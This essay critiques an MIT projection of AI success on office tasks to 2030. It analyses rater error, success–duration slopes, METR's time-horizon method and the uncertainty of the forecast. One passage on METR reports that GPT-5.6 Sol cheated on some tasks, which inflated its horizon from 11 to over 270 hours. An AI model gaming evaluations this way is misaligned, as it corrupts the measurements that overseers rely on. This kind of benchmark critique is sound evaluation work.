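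There is no such averaging for individual tasks. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) found that for many common metrics, even five to ten ratings per item are too few for reliable statistical tests. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) treat test design as a trade-off between the number of items and the number of raters per item. The MIT researchers chose one extreme, using about 12,000 instances with one rater each, which is a sensible way to estimate an average over thousands of tasks.

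### Errors that raters miss

Disagreement that cancels out is fairly harmless. Errors that raters overlook are a bigger threat to the premise, because every one of them pushes the success rate up. Let *p* be the share of answers that really are acceptable, *a* the chance that a rater rejects an acceptable answer, and *b* the chance that a rater accepts an unacceptable one. Then

measured success rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

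If *p* is 60% and both kinds of mistake happen 10% of the time, the measured rate is 58%, which is close to the truth. If raters reject only 5% of acceptable answers but accept 25% of unacceptable ones, it is 67%. (Wrongful rejections also keep the measured rate below 100%, however good the models become.)

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the final text may be an imperfect proxy for how well a model did the task. They reply that many employers also judge work by the final output, and that the resulting noise is unlikely to bias their estimates materially. The first reply is reasonable. The second holds only if scoring some answers too high and others too low roughly balances out, and there is some reason to doubt that it does with language models. They write fluently whether or not they have the facts right, so a bad answer can look very much like a good one.

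Professionals with much more at stake than a Prolific participant have let such errors through. Bove recounts that the consultancy Deloitte delivered reports full of fabrications to government clients in Australia and Canada. A law firm apologised after fake AI-generated citations appeared in a bankruptcy filing. These cases became news because somebody found the errors, so they don't show how often errors go unnoticed. The researchers could estimate that by planting known errors in some of the answers and counting how many raters still give those answers a 7 or more.

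Raters probably miss more errors on some tasks than on others. A restaurant bill is easy to check because all the prices are in the prompt. A nine-month leadership programme is harder to check because its faults might appear only when supervisors drop out or the budget runs short in month six, which the rater can't foresee. If raters miss more errors in the answers to long tasks, the measured success rates for those tasks are too high, and models appear to handle long tasks better than they do.

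Missed errors could produce a rising trend by themselves. Suppose that 55% of frontier models' answers were acceptable in both 2024 and 2025 and raters accepted all of these, but newer models wrote more convincingly, so raters also passed one in three unacceptable answers instead of one in ten. The measured success rate would rise from about 60% to 70% without any improvement in the work. That is close to the increase the MIT researchers found for tasks of an hour and a half. This is an extreme case, and it is hard to believe that models made no real progress in those years. But a smaller effect of the same kind would be undetectable in the data, and the projection would extrapolate it to 2030 as a gain in ability.

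### How good the work has to be

Whether a score of 7 is good enough depends on what the work is for. It is fine for an email that arranges a meeting, because a clumsy sentence does no harm and a short reply can correct a wrong date. For a contract, though, a 7 may be useless, since a client pays a lawyer partly to be sure that nothing in the document will cause trouble years later.

A higher threshold solves only part of this problem. A 9 means that the rater considers the answer better overall than an average worker's. A well-organised contract with one disastrous clause could get a 9 from a rater who misses the clause. So the projection of 78–91% for superior work in 2030 is not a forecast of error-free work. Axios similarly distinguishes "good enough" from reliable.

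A firm can decide whether to use answers unchecked by comparing two costs. Checking is worth the trouble when

chance of failure × cost of a failure > cost of checking

This example uses a failure rate of 7%, from the middle of the 2030 projection, and assumes for simplicity that a check catches every failure. If a bad email wastes five minutes, the expected loss is about 20 seconds per email, which is less than the time it takes to read one carefully. If a bad contract costs $50,000 and a lawyer charges $500 to review each one, the expected loss is $3,500 per contract, so the firm should pay for the review until the success rate passes 99%. The costs are invented, but the gap between the two cases is realistic. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect that widespread automation may be some distance away where there is little tolerance for errors, even if success rates keep rising at their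 recent pace.

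## How success falls as tasks get longer

The success–duration curve gives the success rate at each task duration. In the MIT data it slopes down, but gently. Mertens and colleagues fit it with a logistic equation, which makes the log-odds of success a straight line against the logarithm of duration:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*))

Here *T* is the task duration in minutes, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* is its slope. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 minutes to 100 counts as the same increase as going from 100 to 1,000.

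For minimally sufficient work, across all 41 models, *a* is 1.02 and *b* is −0.27. Making a task ten times as long therefore lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which multiplies the odds by about 0.76 and would reduce a 60% success rate to 53.4%. The fitted success rate is 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A task has to become 32 times as long for the success rate to fall from 60% to 50%.

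The slope is much the same for average-quality work (−0.26) and a little flatter for superior work (−0.21). It is steeper for large models (−0.32) than for small ones (−0.23), so the advantage of large models shrinks as tasks get longer. In all these cases, task length is a poor predictor of individual ratings, improving predictions by only about 0.5% on a standard measure of fit.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

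The slope determines whether progress looks like a crashing wave or a rising tide. The table shows two invented curves, a steep one with a slope of −6 and a flat one with the MIT slope of −0.27, each for an old model and a new one.

| Task duration | Steep curve, old model | Steep curve, new model | Flat curve, old model | Flat curve, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100% | 100% | 60% | 82% |
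| 1 hour | 95% | 100% | 53% | 78% |
| 10 hours | 5% | 95% | 47% | 73% |
| 100 hours | 0% | 5% | 40% | 67% |
| Average | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The average rises by 25 points in both cases. On the steep curve, nearly all of the gain comes from ten-hour tasks, which go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. People who do that kind of work would see AI become good at it within one generation of models, while colleagues with longer tasks would notice little change. On the flat curve, tasks of every length gain between 22 and 27 points.

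Mertens and colleagues conclude from their flat curve that AI is unlikely to take workers by surprise. This goes slightly further than the curve supports, because a flat curve rules out only waves that move through tasks in order of length. If each new model went from always failing to always succeeding at a random tenth of all tasks, of any length, the average success rate would rise smoothly at every duration, but the change would be sudden for the people who do those tasks.

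The researchers compared old and new models within job families, and most families improved by similar amounts. But a job family contains about 300 of the study's tasks on average, enough that averaging would hide sudden jumps on single tasks. This weakens the reassurance to workers but not the 2030 projection, which only needs the averages to rise steadily.

### METR's time horizon

The evidence for a steep curve comes mainly from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files contains commands for the computer. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest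 take up to 30 hours. Software scores every attempt.

METR timed skilled professionals to measure how long the tasks take people. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's duration as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, but the researchers estimated the duration themselves for 21 tasks. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task, with software that let it use tools and work through many steps.

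Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate logistic curve for each model and defined its 50% time horizon as the task duration at which the curve crosses 50% success. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over those six years the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days. If that continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

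A model with a two-hour time horizon is unreliable on two-hour tasks, because it succeeds at only about half of them. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So, at least for software, an average success rate depends partly on what share of the tasks the model can do and partly on chance in each attempt.

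METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40–100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its time horizon about every 20 months. Many of these figures are rough because few of the benchmarks came with human timings or task-by-task results.

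In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. This set also soon had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take that long. Metavert also reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure.

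Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

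### How far to trust the horizon

Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, published a list of its limitations through METR in January 2026. A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own, and AI usually finishes much faster. Time horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and on some sets of tasks the method doesn't work at all. METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined, whereas most projects that take people months involve collaboration. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa still defends the long-run doubling time because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even timing errors that depend on task length would hardly change the estimated growth rate.

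That defence is sound for the years since 2019 but weaker for the recent acceleration, which is measured on only a few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict.

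Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps look the same on METR's graph. Over the whole range, the time people take still predicts quite well which software tasks AI will fail.

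### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own. At that slope, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to 34%. METR's average for individual models is even steeper, at about −2.0 in the same units. The MIT figure is probably less steep because it averages over models of very different ability.

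The difference considerably affects how quickly success rates rise. With METR's average slope and a horizon that doubles every four months, the success rate on a task of fixed length would take a little over three years to rise from 5% to 95%. With the MIT estimate that the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year, it would take about 14 years.

A flat slope also makes the time horizon almost meaningless. If extended far enough, the MIT curve for all models crosses 50% success at about 100 hours and 80% at 2.5 seconds. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. In the MIT data, it lowers them by 0.08. When a curve is nearly flat, a small upward shift moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way to the right, so Mertens and colleagues put little weight on their own doubling time of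 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's.

METR's tasks include some that take only seconds and that recent models almost always get right, but these explain little of the gap. When the MIT researchers removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope hardly changed, from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't explain the gap either, because it ends at 30 minutes. About 80% of the MIT instances take between 30 minutes and 25 hours, where METR's curve is steep.

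Workers may also have misjudged how long the tasks take. Each duration in the MIT data is one worker's estimate, and random errors flatten the curve by mixing long tasks in with short ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by assuming a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the reported durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when half of the estimates were at least 5.5 times too high or too low. They consider errors that large implausible.

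However, the simulation treats the reported durations as correct before it adds the errors. If the reported durations already contain errors, the true ones must be closer together, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the curve. By a rough calculation from the spread of the reported durations, a median error of about 2.4 would be enough. People can easily be that far off when they estimate a task they have only read about, especially since working speeds vary so much. In one of METR's experiments, outside contractors took 5–18 times as long to fix software problems as the software's maintainers did.

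Even so, errors of that size would account for about three-quarters of the variation in reported durations (on a logarithmic scale), which is hard to believe when the tasks range from a restaurant bill to a nine-month leadership programme. If the median error were a factor of two, the true slope would be about −0.5. Misjudged durations could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

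Pooling many models into one curve could also hide steeper curves for individual models. The MIT researchers fitted a separate curve to each model and found that few were steeper than the pooled one.

Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason may be the kind of work. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a definite right answer, while office tasks usually have many acceptable answers. METR's work on other domains supports the idea that length matters more for some tasks than for others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30–60 minutes. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require many more steps than questions about short ones.

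The subject of the work can't be the whole explanation, though, because computing and mathematics tasks in the MIT study have a slope of −0.29, close to the average. How the models do the tasks may matter more. In METR's tests, models go through many steps, and one bad mistake can make the finished program fail its test. In the MIT study, models write a single answer, and a person decides whether it looks good enough.

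The remaining possibility is that raters overlook more failures in long tasks. The researchers argue that their 700-word limit would, if anything, have lowered success rates most on long tasks and made the curve steeper. But the limit also turns a week's work into a short plan, which contains fewer details to get wrong, and the rater can't see how the plan would turn out. For example, if raters accepted 10% of the bad answers to ten-minute tasks and 40% of the bad answers to 17-hour tasks, and never rejected a good one, the measured success rates of 68% and 55% would correspond to true rates of 64% and 25%. The true slope would then be about −0.8, which would close most of the gap with METR's.

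These error rates are invented, and the study provides no way to check them. Specialists could check them by spending a few hours on each of a sample of long answers, or by trying to carry out the plans. Until then, the flat curve is better evidence of how often workers approve short answers to long tasks than of how often AI could do those tasks. The 2030 projection has the same weakness, especially for the longest tasks.

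### Slopes by job family

The slope also differs between occupations, which the pooled value of −0.27 does not show. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope for each of 22 job families, and in 11 of them it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table gives some examples, with 95% margins of error calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Job family | Ratings | Slope | Margin of error |
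|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computing and mathematics | 5,755 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Education | 6,050 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.03 |
| Protective service | 925 | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | −0.06 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
| Legal | 600 | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.46 |

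A slope can differ from zero without being statistically significant. Education and protective service have the same estimated slope, but only education's is significant, because it has more than six times as many ratings. For legal work, the data are too limited to rule out either the pooled slope or a moderate rise with duration. Healthcare practitioners are the clearest case of a flat curve, since they have many ratings and a slope close to zero.

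No job family's slope is close to METR's, even at the steep end of its margin of error. Averaging a few occupations with steep slopes and many with flat ones therefore does not explain the gap between the two studies.

Some of the pooled slope reflects differences between occupations rather than the effect of task length. Engineering and computing tasks average more than 20 hours and have success rates of about 55%, while healthcare support tasks average 1.3 hours and have a success rate of 68%. When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope fell to −0.17, or about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in duration. The 2030 projection applies one slope to all occupations, so it could underestimate success on long healthcare tasks and overestimate it on long engineering tasks.

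### A chain of critical steps

Why should length matter at all? One common answer is that a long task is a chain of steps and a serious mistake at any step ruins the result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. In the simplest version, a task has *n* critical steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*:

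success rate = *q*^*n*

If the number of steps is proportional to duration, the success rate has a half-life. A model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord (2025) considers this idea for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. A half-life fits those results only roughly, because it implies an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR measured one four to six times shorter.

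The simple version greatly underestimates success on longer tasks in the MIT data. Given a 68% success rate on ten-minute tasks, it predicts 0.68^10, or about 2%, on 100-minute tasks, while the fitted rate is 62%.

Mertens and colleagues therefore propose a more flexible version, in which the number of critical steps *N* need not grow in proportion to duration:

*N* = *N*₀*T*^γ

The exponent γ says how quickly critical steps accumulate. If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many. If γ is 0.3, it has only twice as many. The number of steps that a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies from one attempt to the next, and the attempt succeeds if that number is at least *N*. If the logarithm of that number follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with spread σ, the result is exactly the success–duration curve, with slope

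*b* = −γ/σ

A flat curve can therefore mean that long tasks have few extra critical steps (a small γ), or that how far a model gets before failing varies a lot between attempts (a large σ). Mertens and colleagues attribute the differences in slope between job families to γ, but the data determine only the ratio γ/σ. A slope of −0.27 fits a γ of 0.27 with a σ of 1 as well as it fits a γ of 1 with a σ of 3.7.

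If the chance of a fatal mistake is instead the same at every step, a fall in success from 68% to only 55% implies that a 17-hour task has just one and a half times as many critical steps as a ten-minute task. That ratio is very hard to believe for the work itself, but it is plausible for the written answers, since both are under 700 words. On this reading, success falls so little because the answers to long tasks are hardly longer than the answers to short ones.

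The same curve could also arise without any chain, if each task were either within a model's abilities or beyond them and the share within them fell from 68% to 55% as tasks got longer. METR's repeated runs give this some support. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI attempted the same task several times, all the results agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if only duration and luck decided each run. Whether an AI succeeds therefore depends a lot on features of the task other than its length.

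Mertens and colleagues offer the chain as one possible explanation, but their estimates do not rely on it. They did not count critical steps or record where an answer first went wrong. A direct test would compare tasks that take people equally long but contain different numbers of dependent steps, giving each model several attempts at each task.

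## How the yearly gain is measured and carried forward to 2030

The success–duration curve compares tasks of different lengths, but a forecast also has to compare models of different ages. Mertens and colleagues therefore add each model's release date to the curve. With 31,596 ratings of frontier models, they get

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ *T* + 0.411 *R*

where *T* is the task duration in minutes and *R* is the model's release date in years after 1 January 2023.

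The researchers give duration in unspecified "time units", but using minutes reproduces their published results. They report fitted success rates of 67.0%, 56.6% and 44.0% in spring 2024 for tasks at the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles of duration, which are about six minutes, 2.75 hours and five days. With *T* in minutes and a date of 1 April 2024, the equation gives 67.1%, 56.7% and 44.1%. With *T* in hours, it gives 69% for the median task. The 99th-percentile figure matches only if "five days" means 120 hours, which is three ordinary working weeks.

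The first coefficient, 0.438, is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task for a model released on 1 January 2023, or a 61% success rate. It only fixes the height of the curve, since the study had no models that old and hardly any tasks that short. The second, −0.308, is the slope, meaning that a task ten times as long has 0.73 times the odds of success. This slope for frontier models is slightly steeper than the −0.27 for all 41 models together, probably because most frontier models are large.

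The third coefficient, 0.411, is the release-date trend. Since e^0.411 is about 1.5, the odds of success are about 1.5 times as high for models released a year later, whatever the length of the task. If a model succeeds twice for every failure, one released a year later would succeed about three times for every failure, and one released the year after that about 4.5 times.

Release date stands in for everything that changed between older and newer models, including computing power, training data, training methods and possibly how convincing the answers look to raters. The equation therefore can't show which of these produced the gain, or what would happen to the gain if one of them stalled.

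### The projection, worked through

The median task takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, and the base-10 logarithm of 165 is 2.217. For a model released in April 2024, *R* is 1.25, so

log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 × 2.217 + 0.411 × 1.25 = 0.27

Those log-odds correspond to 1.31 successes per failure, or a success rate of 57%. For July 2025, *R* is 2.5, the log-odds are 0.78 and the success rate is 69%. For January 2030, *R* is 7 and the log-odds are 2.63, which correspond to about 14 successes per failure, or a success rate of 93%.

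| Task duration | April 2024 | July 2025 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 77% | 96% |
| 2.75 hours | 57% | 69% | 93% |
| 120 hours | 44% | 57% | 89% |

The figures for 2025 and 2030 are a calculation from the coefficients, not numbers that Mertens and colleagues print.

The calculated range for January 2030 is 89–96%, slightly narrower than the published 88–97%. Choosing a different date doesn't remove the difference. When the 120-hour task reaches 88%, in the autumn of 2029, the six-minute task is at 95%. Rounding may explain most of the difference. The researchers' graph shows curves for starting success rates in steps of ten points, and the curves that start at 40% and 70%, just outside the observed range of 44–67%, reach 88% and 96%.

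The April version of the study, which used 8,953 ratings of frontier models, had a steeper slope (−0.387) and a smaller yearly gain (0.369). Its equation gives 85–95% for January 2030, so the new data raised the projection by four points for the longest tasks and by one for the shortest.

### Three measures of speed

Mertens and colleagues use one equation to describe the pace of progress in three ways, which give quite different impressions. For tasks lasting between five minutes and 24 hours, success rates rose by 7.9–10 percentage points a year, and failure rates halved every 2.2–2.8 years. The task duration that models can handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

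The first two even disagree about which tasks improved faster. In percentage points, the 24-hour tasks did, with a gain of 10 points a year against 7.9 for the five-minute tasks. They started close to 50%, where a given gain in log-odds adds the most points. But failure rates halved sooner on the short tasks. If *p* is the success rate,

halving time of the failure rate = ln 2 / (0.411 *p*)

This gives 2.2 years at a success rate of 77% and 2.8 years at 61%. A model with a higher success rate has fewer failures left, so the same gain in log-odds removes a larger share of them. Neither ranking is evidence that models are improving faster at one task length than at another, because the equation assumes the same gain in log-odds for both.

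The two measures also diverge as success rates approach 100%. By January 2030 the success rate on the median task would rise by only 2.6 points a year, about a quarter of its earlier pace, but the failure rate would halve every 1.8 years, faster than in 2025. An office that uses AI for drafts would barely notice the extra points, but one that has to correct every failure would have half as much correcting to do in less than two years.

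Higher quality thresholds cause a similar confusion, because doubling times are shorter but failure rates take longer to halve. Mertens and colleagues write that progress is "even faster" for average-quality and superior work, where the doubling times are 2.4 and 1.6 months. Failure rates take 2.3–3.1 years to halve for average quality and 3.2–4.5 years for superior quality, partly because success rates are lower at those thresholds.

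The yearly gain in log-odds seems to be somewhat larger for superior work. In the researchers' projections, some curves for superior work end up higher by 2030 than curves for minimally sufficient work that start at the same success rate. They attribute this to the different lengths of the tasks behind those curves. But under their equation, two tasks with the same starting success rate can diverge only if their yearly gains differ. The April data are also consistent with a larger gain for superior work. On 100-minute tasks, models from 2025 were ahead of older ones by 0.32 in log-odds for minimally sufficient work, 0.37 for average quality and 0.40 for superior quality, although these differences are well within the margin of error.

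### Why the doubling time depends on the slope

The doubling time of 2.7 months is the most striking of the three figures and the least informative. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.093. A year of progress raises them by 0.411. So models make up for a doubling in length in 0.093/0.411 of a year, which is 2.7 months. In general,

doubling time in years = 0.301 × steepness of the slope / yearly gain in log-odds

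When the curve is flatter, success falls less each time a task doubles in length, and new models make up the loss sooner. The table keeps the yearly gain at 0.411 and changes only the slope.

| Slope | Where it comes from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | Invented, almost flat | 8 days |
| −0.308 | MIT frontier models | 2.7 months |
| −1.08 | METR's data, all models together | 9.5 months |
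| −2.0 | METR's data, average of individual models | 18 months |

Progress at each task duration is the same in every row, but someone who knew only the doubling times would think AI was improving about 65 times as fast in the first row as in the last.

Nguyen and Fithian explain that a much longer time horizon exaggerates an AI's advantage over another if its success rate is only slightly higher both on tasks as long as its own horizon and on tasks as long as the other's. They give the MIT study as an example where duration predicts success poorly. By the MIT equation, the task duration at which frontier models succeed 60% of the time rose from one hour in April 2024 to 46 hours in July 2025. Over the same period, success rose by about 11 points on one-hour tasks (from 60% to 71%) and by about 13 points on 46-hour tasks (from 47% to 60%). This is real progress, but the 46-fold increase in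 the horizon overstates it.

Extending the same calculation to January 2030 gives a 60% horizon of more than 5,000 years of round-the-clock work. This figure isn't credible, since the longest tasks in the study take a few weeks. The projected success rates are more reasonable, partly because they stay within the range of durations that workers rated.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, but their summary gives the doubling time and then immediately places their rates of improvement at the upper end of existing estimates. Measured by doubling time, their rates do look faster than METR's. METR's January 2026 re-estimate gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a critique of METR's forecasts, puts the recent doubling time at about four months.

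But progress at a given task duration was slower in the MIT study. With METR's average slope of −2.0, these two doubling times correspond to yearly log-odds gains of 1.1 and 1.8, compared with 0.41 in the MIT study.

A longer time horizon is also a poor guide to how much labour AI saves. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix.

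The two groups also estimate their trends differently. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates time horizons, so a steady rise is a finding from its data. Mertens and colleagues include the release date in their equation, so their main estimate has to be a straight line in log-odds. To check it, they also fitted a separate curve for each quarter, with its own slope, and those estimates lay reasonably close to the line. That supports a steady gain over the six quarters in the data, but six estimates are too few to distinguish a straight line from a slight curve.

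### Newer models and larger models

The equation gives every task the same yearly gain, whatever its length. To test this assumption, Mertens and colleagues compared the 25 models from 2025 with the 16 from 2023 and 2024. The two curves had almost identical slopes, −0.27 and −0.28, so the newer curve is simply higher.

They got a different result when they compared models by size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths that training sets. The researchers classed 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters as large and the other 21 as small. Large models did better at every length in the data, but their lead was widest on short tasks. The April version contains enough detail to calculate the advantage at particular durations:

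| Comparison | 10-minute tasks | 17-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Large models over small ones | 0.48 in log-odds (10 points) | 0.29 in log-odds (7 points) |
| Models from 2025 over older ones | 0.32 in log-odds (7 points) | 0.32 in log-odds (8 points) |

Mertens and colleagues describe the gain from model size on long tasks as modest. At seven points, it is smaller than the gain from size on short tasks, but about the same as the gain from newer models on long tasks. They suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining shorter tasks, which a larger model doesn't automatically receive. They don't test this explanation.

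Of the 25 newer models, 14 are large, compared with only 6 of the 16 older ones. When the researchers accounted for size, the advantage of newer models on 100-minute tasks fell from 0.32 to 0.25 in log-odds. Size therefore explains some of the apparent effect of age, but most of that effect remains.

The classification is also approximate. Several companies do not disclose the size of their models, so the researchers relied on estimates. They counted all of a model's parameters, even if it uses only a fraction of them at a time, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B counts as large although it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each fragment of text it processes.

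If developers keep improving models as they did between 2023 and 2025, it is reasonable to assume that tasks of all lengths will gain equally. If they instead relied more on model size alone, long tasks would probably gain less than short ones, and the projected 88% for the longest tasks would be too high.

The researchers also tested whether the slope changes over time by adding a term for this to the equation. In the April version, the slope became steeper by 0.032 a year, with a margin of error from 0.13 steeper to 0.07 flatter. This doesn't show that the slope changed, though it is only weak evidence that it stayed the same. The central estimate would lower April's projection for a 120-hour task in January 2030 from 85% to 82%, and the pessimistic end of the margin would lower it to about 65%, by a rough calculation. The July version has far more ratings, which should narrow the margin,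 and the test again showed no significant change.

### The models behind the trend

The researchers measured the yearly gain using only frontier models, which they listed for each quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025. The first quarter's list has three models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The last has ten, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can stay on the list for several quarters, and 20 of the 41 models appear at least once.

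This definition of the frontier is broad. The last quarter includes GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers sell as cheaper alternatives to their best models. The projection therefore describes a typical leading model, and the best model of 2030 could do better. A user who writes a careful prompt for each task could also get better results, since the researchers gave every model the same general instructions and used default settings.

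Using only frontier models makes sense for a forecast of what AI will be able to do. An average over all 41 models would depend on how many small ones the researchers happened to include from each year. The choice of frontier models could still make progress look faster than it was, if the 2024 list left out a strong model or the 2025 list left out a weak one. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter list, which had 14 models in the April version, and got broadly similar results. The gain also does not come mainly from large models replacing small ones, because two of the eight frontier models from before 2025 were small, as were two of the twelve from 2025.

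The small number of models makes the trend less certain than 31,596 ratings suggest. Extra ratings give a more precise estimate of how good GPT-5 is, but they don't show whether another company's model from the same month would have been equally good. The researchers' margins of error account for the tendency of one worker's five ratings to be similar, but not for similarity among the thousand or more ratings that each model receives.

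Suppose models released at the same time typically differ by 0.2 in log-odds, which is about five percentage points at a success rate of 60%. With 20 models spread over about two years, the margin of error on the yearly gain would be around ±0.15. The 2030 projection for the median task would range from 87% to 97%, even if the trend continued unchanged. The figure of 0.2 is invented, but the researchers could estimate the real one from their ratings.

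Workers kept rating answers until July 2026, which made the estimates more precise but gave no information about models released after August 2025. By December 2026, the first 16 months of the projection had passed. For models released that month, the equation predicts success rates of about 86% on six-minute tasks, 80% on the median task and 70% on 120-hour tasks.

Researchers could test this forecast before 2030. If 400 workers each rated one answer from a new frontier model on a task that takes about 2.75 hours, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish the predicted 80% from the 69% of July 2025.

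## Why the 2030 figure could be too high or too low

The forecast assumes that frontier models will keep gaining 0.41 in log-odds a year until 2030. Mertens and colleagues measured that gain over about 15 months, from spring 2024 to summer 2025, and extended it by almost four and a half years, more than three times the length of the period they measured.

### What the confidence bands leave out

The 90% confidence band around each projected curve accounts only for sampling error in the yearly gain, the uncertainty that comes from rating a limited number of answers. The standard error of the gain is 0.020, so the band covers yearly gains between 0.38 and 0.44. That range puts the January 2030 success rate on the median task, which takes a person 2.75 hours, between 92% and 94%.

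The narrow range is justified only if the log-odds rise in a straight line until 2030. Collecting more ratings narrows the range but doesn't make a straight line more likely. The April version had fewer than a third as many ratings of frontier models and a standard error almost twice as large, but both versions cover the same period, up to August 2025.

The band also doesn't include the effect of chance differences between the 20 frontier models, which alone could widen the range to roughly 87–97%. But most of the uncertainty about 2030 comes from the assumption about how progress continues after those 15 months, and a study would need that assumption even if it included hundreds of models from that period.

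### What changed between April and July

The headline ranges of the two versions, 80–95% by 2029 in April and 88–97% by 2030 in July, cover slightly different tasks. The April range leaves out the shortest and longest 5% of tasks, while the July range leaves out only the shortest and longest 1%. Comparing the versions at a single task duration avoids this problem, so the success rates below are calculated for the median task from the two published equations.

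| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all models | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Slope for frontier models | −0.387 | −0.308 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.369 | 0.411 |
| Success rate in January 2029 | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Success rate in January 2030 | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| Doubling time of task duration | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |

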